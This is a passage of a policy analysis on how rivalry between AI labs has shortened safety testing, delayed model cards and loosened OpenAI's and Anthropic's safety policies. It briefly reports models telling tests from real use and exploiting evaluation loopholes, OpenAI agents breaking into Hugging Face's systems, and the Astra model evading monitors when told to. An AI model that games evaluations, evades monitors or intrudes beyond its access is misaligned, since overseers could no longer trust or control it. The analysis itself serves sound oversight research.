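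ChatGPT made it a real possibility that a rival would displace Google. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, redirected the work of many teams. He denied being the one who used the phrase "code red", according to Fortune (2023). Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May. This reassignment is the closest thing to a documented diversion of safety staff in either company's emergency, though some of those staff may have worked on making the new products safer. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023, according to a New York Times report republished by the Deccan Herald.

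Google also lowered some of its standards. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Google scored products for readiness in several categories before releasing them. In December 2022 its AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, told the group that reviewed products against Google's AI principles that faster releases might require some compromises. Child safety would still need a score of 100 percent, but 80 or 85 percent might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Much as the reputation models would predict, Google relaxed a standard whose failures are harder to see and kept the one where a failure would cause the worst scandal.

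Employees who tried Google's new chatbot, Bard, before its release in March 2023 found serious faults. One reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February, another internal message, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, asked colleagues not to launch it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which team members had concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

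Gennai replied that the decision was shared. By this account, Gennai added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The "experiment" label also had a commercial purpose. Employees said Google's leaders expected the public to forgive an experiment's shortcomings, which would limit the damage from a visible failure.

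The emergency explains only some of the problems with Google's reviews. Google had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, between December 2020 and February 2021, long before ChatGPT's release. Employees said most ethics reviews of products were voluntary. The responsible AI team lost at least three people in the January 2023 layoffs, but those layoffs affected about 12,000 people across the company. The link to competition is clearest for the lower readiness scores, because Gennai proposed them in the month of the code red and gave faster releases as the reason.

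Google took these steps because it feared losing business, before any large loss was apparent. Bard had already launched when news came out in April 2023 that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the search engine on its phones, which put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk.

### OpenAI after Gemini 3

By late 2025 the positions had reversed, as Goldman (2025) pointed out in Fortune. In November, Google's Gemini 3 passed OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a public ranking based on people's choices between two models' answers. Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI at the start of December. He wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal account republished by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The Associated Press (2025) reported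 that Altman's memo also put off other projects, including advertisements, a personal assistant named Pulse, and agents to help users with shopping and health.

None of these projects is safety work, and delaying an agent that handles health questions also delays its risks. But a list of delayed projects would not show whether safety researchers moved to other tasks or had less computing power.

The memo's top priority raises more concern than its cuts. Altman wanted OpenAI to reach the top of rankings such as LM Arena through "better use of user signals", meaning data on which answers users prefer. OpenAI had relied heavily on these signals to train GPT-4o. After the model flattered users in April 2025, the company promised to give less weight to their immediate approval. According to the Journal, some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make a model unsafe, but the signals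 had greatly increased daily use of ChatGPT. Altman now believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects, and a spokeswoman said it balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. The Journal reports that executives overruled employees who had asked for more time to improve the model, but does not say whether those employees were worried about safety. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red explained the launch date. She said that the model had been in development for many months and that OpenAI released models only when it was confident that staff had followed its safety protocols. Customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before the code red.

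Simo's timeline shows that OpenAI did not build GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but the emergency could still have affected how long it waited to release the model. The customers' tests are also weak evidence about safety, because companies such as the file manager Box and the legal startup Harvey were well placed to judge whether the model did their work well but much less likely to check whether it could help strangers cause harm.

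Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. A lab's response may therefore depend more on the business its managers expect to lose than on what it actually loses.

OpenAI has also used an emergency to improve safety. In spring 2025 it declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and assigned more people and resources to the problem. It declared another in October, after Google's image generator Nano Banana had drawn users to Gemini, and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT's growth. That same month, OpenAI said it had changed GPT-5 so that 65 percent fewer of its responses fell short of the company's mental health guidelines. A push for growth therefore does not necessarily stop safety work.

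### From months of testing to days

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the most direct evidence that a rival's plans shortened safety testing. For *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) interviewed current and former employees and others familiar with the company. Sources said OpenAI chose 13 May because Google's developer conference was due to open the next day. One said that teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The teams asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for the safety teams, but said this date could not change.

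The Washington Post, in a report republished by the Sun Journal, said the main tests took a single week. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, said this was enough time but admitted that it had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed the tests and scheduled human evaluators in several cities. OpenAI had also agreed to launch an earlier version, which it had already tested, if the results were alarming. These preparations make the short testing period less reckless, although OpenAI warned its safety advisers that they would have limited time to analyse the results.

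Kahn and colleagues' source said OpenAI launched GPT-4o on a preliminary judgement that it was safe, before completing or verifying all the tests. A researcher later found that the model might pose a high risk of persuading people to change their beliefs. OpenAI had rated that risk as medium, and blamed the higher rating on a flaw in the later tests. It denied cutting corners or letting competitors influence its timetable, but promised to allow more time in future.

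In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a much larger reduction. The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, says OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days to evaluate its new o3 model. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) says the report drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models for outside organisations. They attributed the change to competition, including from DeepSeek.

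The Financial Times also described two ways the tests may have become less thorough. OpenAI had promised to check whether fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised data, could make its models more useful for purposes such as developing biological weapons, but it had checked only older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development, so the results might not apply to the version it released.

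OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that its checkpoints were almost identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency argument has some merit. If software can ask a model 10,000 questions overnight, a lab loses nothing by not having people spend weeks asking them. But automation saves less time when experts have to look for dangers that no test covers yet, or when managers have to interpret ambiguous results.

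Automated tests have also become less trustworthy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They say competition creates trade-offs between speed and safety, but they do not estimate how much it has shortened testing. Tests still affected releases despite this competition. In 2025, according to the report, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

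Faster tests also help less if a lab lacks experienced people to interpret them. Kahn and colleagues reported that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned in the six months before October 2024. Gizmodo has since reported that Heidecke is leaving too, as several earlier heads of safety teams did. These departures may leave fewer people with the standing to ask for a delay, but they do not prove that OpenAI's tests got worse, since researchers leave for many reasons.

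### Late and missing safety reports

A lab's safety report, often called a model card or system card, describes how the lab tested a model and what it found. If the lab publishes the report with the model, outsiders can examine the evidence before many people depend on the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without such a report, despite commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). Google's announcement of the model did not mention safety, according to Transformer.

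Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. In it, Google promised a fuller technical report once the model was generally available and a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Another Fortune (2025) article describes a later letter in which British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its commitment to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks.

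The AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that the missing results suggested Google had launched the model before it finished testing. But he acknowledged that, since Google still called the model a "preview", it might have finished the tests and be withholding the results until all its users had access. Withheld results would still be a problem for outsiders, but a less serious one than unfinished tests.

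OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. The company said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, objected that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing evaluations of powerful recent models. A less capable model may, however, need fewer new tests than one that extends what AI can do. In the same week as the release, OpenAI also changed its safety policy to take rivals' releases into account.

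Labs reported some evaluations late even before the present contest. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined developers' own evaluations of topics such as fairness and counted 1,302 reported at release and 191 reported later. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 with little publicity and no accompanying report, and published fairness results a year and a half later. The later reports in the sample tended to be more comprehensive, so a lab that publishes quickly may also publish less.

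### Launches without a rival event

The table lists the launches with some evidence of haste or missing documents. Attributing haste to turnover would require knowing how labs behave when no rival has just released something.

| Launch | Nearby rival event | Evidence of haste or missing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, March 2023 | ChatGPT, about four months earlier | Google went ahead despite a negative risk evaluation |
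| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Google's conference, the next day | OpenAI allowed seven to nine days for safety tests |
| o1, September 2024 | None reported | OpenAI overruled staff who thought it was not ready |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | ChatGPT's image mode, at about the same time | Google published the model card about three weeks later |
| o3, April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, about three weeks earlier | OpenAI gave testers days |
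| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, about three weeks earlier | OpenAI published no safety report |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Gemini 3, the previous month | OpenAI refused requests for more time |

Six of these seven launches came close to a rival event, but rival events are so common that most launches would by chance. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model on OpenRouter faces more than one comparable rival release every two weeks. If rival releases came at random times and averaged one every two weeks, about 86 percent of launches would fall within two weeks of one. If only models in the top tenth for capability are counted, which appear about 11 times a year, the figure is about 57 percent.

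The table also leaves out launches that went smoothly, which would make a useful comparison group. Employees are more likely to tell journalists about a rushed release than about an ordinary one, and the times Murati delayed a launch for the safety teams got much less attention.

The o1 launch is the closest the table has to a comparison case, and it suggests that a lab may rush a release even when it isn't responding to a rival's launch. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted to release o1 quickly to impress investors during a funding round, and that OpenAI was still refining the model after its release. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safeguards. Competition may still have played a part, since Altman reportedly wanted to show investors that OpenAI's models were more capable than its competitors'.

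Comparing o3 with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of a rival's release either. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before it had a close competitor in chatbots, but GPT-4 was also a larger and less familiar advance, and OpenAI had fewer automated tests then. Suppose a lab now spends 10 days testing a model when a rival has just released one and 12 days when none has. The rival's release would then account for two days of the drop from six months, and the rest would have other causes.

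Such a comparison could also understate the effect of competition. If a lab expects a new rival model every few weeks, it may shorten testing for every launch. Launches near rival releases would then look as hurried as launches in quiet periods, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that competition made no difference.

In 2026, competing labs have sometimes released models on the same day. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to developers on 24 April, the day DeepSeek released V4 Pro. Neither company could have built or tested its model in response to the other's launch that day, but either might have moved its release forward after hearing rumours. Checking this would require knowing each company's original schedule, how long it tested the model and when it published its safety report.

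A laboratory experiment can separate some of these causes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han) analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people in a simplified race. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen it. The effect of position was less certain. After both players had chosen the safe option, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this estimate was barely statistically significant and was not significant in another version of the analysis.

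The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that people react to a rival's risk-taking than that they react to falling behind. Both results came from exploratory analysis after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Every player faced an opponent under the same competitive rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without a race.

Better records from the labs would make a comparison possible. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that they publish two figures for each new generation of frontier model. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope it set in advance. Without a fixed scope, a lab could shorten the review by asking fewer questions. With these figures for a few dozen launches, researchers could check whether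 reviews get shorter after a rival's release, and whether labs start training the next model before they have dealt with problems in the last one.

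## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

A lab that has just lost the lead is badly placed to decide how much testing its next model needs. It can decide in advance by publishing a safety policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. Fixed rules would apply regardless of who was ahead, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their requirements depend on rivals. OpenAI may require less of itself if a rival is careless, while Anthropic promises to do more if it has a long lead or if its rivals are careful.

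### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in one of the three areas makes existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A "Critical" model could create new ways of causing severe harm, so it needs such safeguards during development as well.

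The adjustment clause deals with a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the world would then be more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and that its own safeguards could reduce the danger less. It may lower its requirements in that area on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done.
2. It judges that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
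3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases such a system. The framework's wording is broader, so an unreleased model could also trigger the clause, though OpenAI would find it much harder to confirm what safeguards a rival had applied to it.

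OpenAI could weaken its safeguards a lot and still be more protective than the rival. If its safeguards rated 80 on a hypothetical scale and the rival's rated 40, OpenAI could go down to 41. The condition on overall risk is the stronger limit, but how much it restrains OpenAI depends on who is ahead. When the careless rival has the better model, attackers already have a better tool than OpenAI's, so OpenAI can argue that loosening its own safeguards adds little risk. That argument fails once OpenAI retakes the lead, but the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards at that point.

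Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose a careless lab's model equips 100 attackers, and four other labs respond by loosening their safeguards, each equipping five more. Each of the four could call its own 5 percent increase negligible, though together they have added 20 percent.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, says the framework is not "much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally leave open how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. If so, OpenAI can relax its standards without using the clause.

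### Astra and the unused clause

There is no sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause. It would have had to announce doing so, and it made no such announcement even in August 2026, when its rules became most burdensome to follow. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

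The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security rules it was introducing. Read strictly, the framework called for a full stop, though Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as what the framework required. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, or that it had by then specified the new controls, which is all the wording requires to end a halt.

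After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had also suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to discover the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring alone uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

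OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted a large training run four days earlier. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, and that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

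OpenAI justified the release by its own safeguards and did not mention those of its rivals. But rivals' conduct can affect its decisions even when it does not use the clause. The committee that reviews safeguards considers four things when deciding whether they are sufficient, and one is the baseline risk from other companies' models. The committee can consider this risk without any conditions being met, and OpenAI does not have to announce when it affects a decision. The lack of an announcement is therefore good evidence that OpenAI has not used the clause, but weaker evidence that rivals had no influence.

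The law may also limit how far OpenAI can lower its standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with rules in California and the European Union, commits it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, but the commitment has no exception for when rivals are careless, so using the clause would not release OpenAI from it.

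### The pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. The original policy set out AI Safety Levels, a series of capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if the protections for the next level were not ready in time.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how an exception to this pledge grew. They wrote the article for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but the views are their own. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer had passed,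 or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government to regulate.

Losing the lead did not release Anthropic from its pledge under the 2023 wording, because a rival having a better model is not an emergency. The 2024 wording could release Anthropic if a less careful rival reached a threshold first, which is an ordinary event when several labs are within months of one another.

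Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its commitments include keeping its "ASL-3" protections, such as software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic moved protection against theft by governments and other well-resourced attackers to the recommendations.

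Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It no longer promises to pause, except in two situations that depend on its competitors.

### What Anthropic promises about its rivals

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, describes three scenarios in an appendix.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay? |
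|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
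| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, a demanding standard. Either Anthropic's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI must plausibly have doubled the overall rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally gain a factor of 3 each year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better methods, or 9 in total, so doubling the rate would mean a factor of 81 in one year. In July, Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The promise to copy a better safeguard has no such threshold and can apply to today's models.

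Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. Each promise takes effect only when there is clear or strong evidence, so Anthropic is not bound when it is unsure. This matters most for unreleased models.

### Three markets

To see how turnover affects these promises, suppose that highly capable models have begun to arrive and that a significant lead means more than three months, since the policy doesn't specify a length.

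In one market Anthropic is 12 months ahead. It has to hold back until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but holding back uses up the lead. If it stops completely while its rivals continue at their usual pace, the lead shrinks to three months after nine months, and the promise lapses even if the safeguards are not ready. Working at half speed would stretch the delay to 18 months but give up the same nine months of progress. In general, the most progress Anthropic can be bound to give up is

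lead − smallest significant lead

With a four-month lead this is one month. If the lead never exceeds three months, it is zero.

In another hypothetical market, Anthropic and three careful rivals take turns in the lead, which changes every three months. Anthropic never has a significant lead, but the matching promise applies, so it has to delay any highly capable model whose safeguards fall short of its rivals'. If the three rivals' safeguards rate 70, 80 and 90 on the imaginary scale, it is unclear from the wording whether Anthropic must reach the lowest, the average or the highest.

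The lead might instead rotate among labs that include careless ones. In that case, neither promise to delay applies, and a single careless lab is enough to cancel the matching promise. Suppose each rival near the frontier has an independent 80 percent chance of being demonstrably careful. The chance that all of them are careful is then about one half with three rivals and about one third with five. When labs catch up quickly, more of them are near the frontier and have to be demonstrably careful.

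The table also shows what OpenAI could do under its adjustment clause in the same position, assuming that only labs near the frontier have dangerous models.

| Market | What binds Anthropic | Could OpenAI lower its requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead | A delay until risk is contained, costing at most nine months of progress | No, because no rival has such a model |
| Lead rotates among careful rivals | Matching their safeguards, with a delay if necessary | No, because rivals have comparable safeguards |
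| Lead rotates among careless rivals | ASL-3 protections and published reports, but no delay | Yes, if it meets the four conditions |

In all three markets, Anthropic also has to try to copy a better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. Turnover weakens this promise least, because it does not depend on who is ahead or on whether the other rivals are careful. If a rival spent $50 million on a monitoring system that Anthropic could reproduce for $40 million, Anthropic would have to try even in the careless market. It would not have to if reproducing the system would cost $200 million. A lab that publishes how its safeguards work therefore strengthens its rivals' obligation to copy them by making them cheaper to reproduce.

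Labs were already copying one another before Anthropic made this promise. OpenAI says the reports on capabilities and safeguards in its 2025 framework parallel Anthropic's. Meta's framework influenced OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023. But escape clauses can spread the same way. OpenAI introduced its adjustment clause six months after Anthropic widened its exception.

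If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own impose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because rivals would impose much of that risk anyway, it must explain in its Risk Report how its risk compares with theirs. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic can still cite a careless rival as a reason to go ahead, but these rules make that more awkward.

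### Starting high or starting low

OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's 2024 policy more than Anthropic's current one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong protections and would lower them only if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker protections and promises stronger ones only if competitors have them or Anthropic has a clear lead.

If labs could see each other's safeguards, the two approaches would often lead to the same result. They differ when a lab is unsure what its rivals are doing. Suppose it can establish whether its rivals are careful only 30 percent of the time. If they are careful, a lab that starts high always has to keep strong protections, while a lab that starts low has to adopt them only 30 percent of the time. If the rivals are careless, the lab that starts low never has to adopt strong protections, while the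 lab that starts high still has to keep them the 70 percent of the time that it cannot confirm its rivals are careless.

The starting point also matters when several labs adopt the same rule. Two labs that each promise strong protections only if the other has them could wait for each other forever. If both start with strong protections and relax them only after confirming that the other has done so, neither has a reason to relax first. As in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, either strong or weak protections can last, and a policy that starts with weak protections makes them the default.

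### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one lab paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It therefore dropped the pledge in anticipation of competitive pressure, before it had lost the lead by pausing.

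The argument is plausible, but the existence of rivals is not enough to support it. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint did some good even though its rivals kept racing. Anthropic's claim that pausing could make the world less safe depends on the paused lab being more careful than those that overtake it, which every lab is inclined to believe about itself. Gan's model leaves out this difference in care.

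Another reason was that the old policy could distort Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very burdensome protections or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also described how much effort even the ASL-3 protections had taken and claimed that security against the most capable governments is not currently possible. A promise to pause until such security was possible could have meant a very long pause.

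### The case against the rewrite

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but became more positive after studying the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. OpenAI's clause creates the same temptation, since OpenAI itself judges whether relaxing its safeguards would meaningfully increase overall risk.

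They value the Risk Reports in particular, because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a pause would have been a credible warning. A report in which Anthropic describes the risk as unacceptable but defends the release would have much less effect. Anthropic also sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

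Other critics feel misled. Many people had understood the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct them. The exception had always been in a footnote, where a careful reader could have found it, but that is a weak defence for a company that had called its policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections.

The timing of the changes gives critics a better argument, because Anthropic has several times loosened a rule when it was becoming hard to meet:

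- In October 2024 it disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.
- In May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 protections, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that their security standard had to stop. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on such people.
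- On 10 February 2026 it reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a detailed case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

Each explanation is reasonable by itself, and the February difficulty is what one would expect if the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Together, though, the changes suggest that a voluntary rule is least dependable when the company is about to have to give something up to follow it. Anthropic didn't need a careless rival or an escape clause to make any of these changes, because it could issue a new version of the policy.

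### Changed promises and changed conduct

A lab can weaken a promise without becoming less careful. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept all its existing protections when it rewrote the policy. By early April, Anthropic had started the ambitious security research projects on its Roadmap and finished a report on improving its safeguards, although starting a project is an easy goal to meet. It also restricted the release of its Mythos model that year.

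Later changes tightened some parts of the policy and loosened others. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic replaced its promise to show fully unredacted reports to all regular staff with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

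OpenAI also acted more cautiously than its wording might suggest. In 2025 it gave itself permission to relax its safeguards because of rivals, but in 2026 it held back its largest training run and strengthened its safeguards after a serious incident and a Critical rating. Because OpenAI was responding to concerns about its own models, the episode does not show how it would respond to a careless rival with a better model.

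The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. Yet Meta's overall score rose from the previous edition and Google's barely changed, so a company can weaken its pledge while its other safety practices hold steady or improve. Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse, but the rewrite cannot fully explain the weaker pledges, because OpenAI's clause came ten months earlier. Competition could have pushed all four companies to weaken their pledges, and so could the approach of thresholds that had seemed distant when they made those pledges.

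Comparing Anthropic's future releases with its old policy would be a more direct test of its conduct. If it releases a model that would have crossed the threshold it removed in February, outsiders could check whether it still made the detailed safety case the old policy required. If so, the rewrite changed little in practice. If Anthropic omitted the safety case and cited competitors' progress as the reason in its Risk Report, that would be strong evidence that competition had lowered its standards.

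A weaker promise can affect rivals even if the lab that made it behaves as before. A credible commitment to pause can slow rivals too, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. If the lab only keeps the option of pausing, rivals have less reason to hold back, because they cannot count on the lab to pause when they are close behind.

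## Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, although it had dropped its pledge to pause six weeks earlier. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but it is unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how attackers could exploit them.

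### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Participants were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. Google was one of the partners, so Anthropic did not withhold the model from all of its rivals.

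Anthropic said it restricted the release because Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected other developers to reach the same ability before long and wanted defenders to have a head start. Before releasing such a model to everyone, Anthropic needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try these first on a less capable model.

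Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) support the claim that the model was unusually capable. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

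A few people reportedly gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Claw Times quotes The Verge as saying that Anthropic "bungled the model's secure release in embarrassing ways".

### How soon OpenAI caught up

A week after the announcement, OpenAI offered vetted security companies and researchers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with looser limits on security work. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presented this as an answer to Mythos. The timing is consistent with that account, but OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) dates the access programme to February, two months before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI also restricted only models it had made more permissive, and expected safeguards like its existing ones to be enough for a broad release of more powerful models.

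OpenAI acted on that view on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, when it released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the simulated company attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as Mythos Preview in AISI's first test.

A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few, two equally able models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before, so Anthropic probably still led, though by much less than in early April.

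On 7 May, OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that this version was meant to be more willing to help with security work than the public one, but not much more capable.

### Nine weeks to a public version

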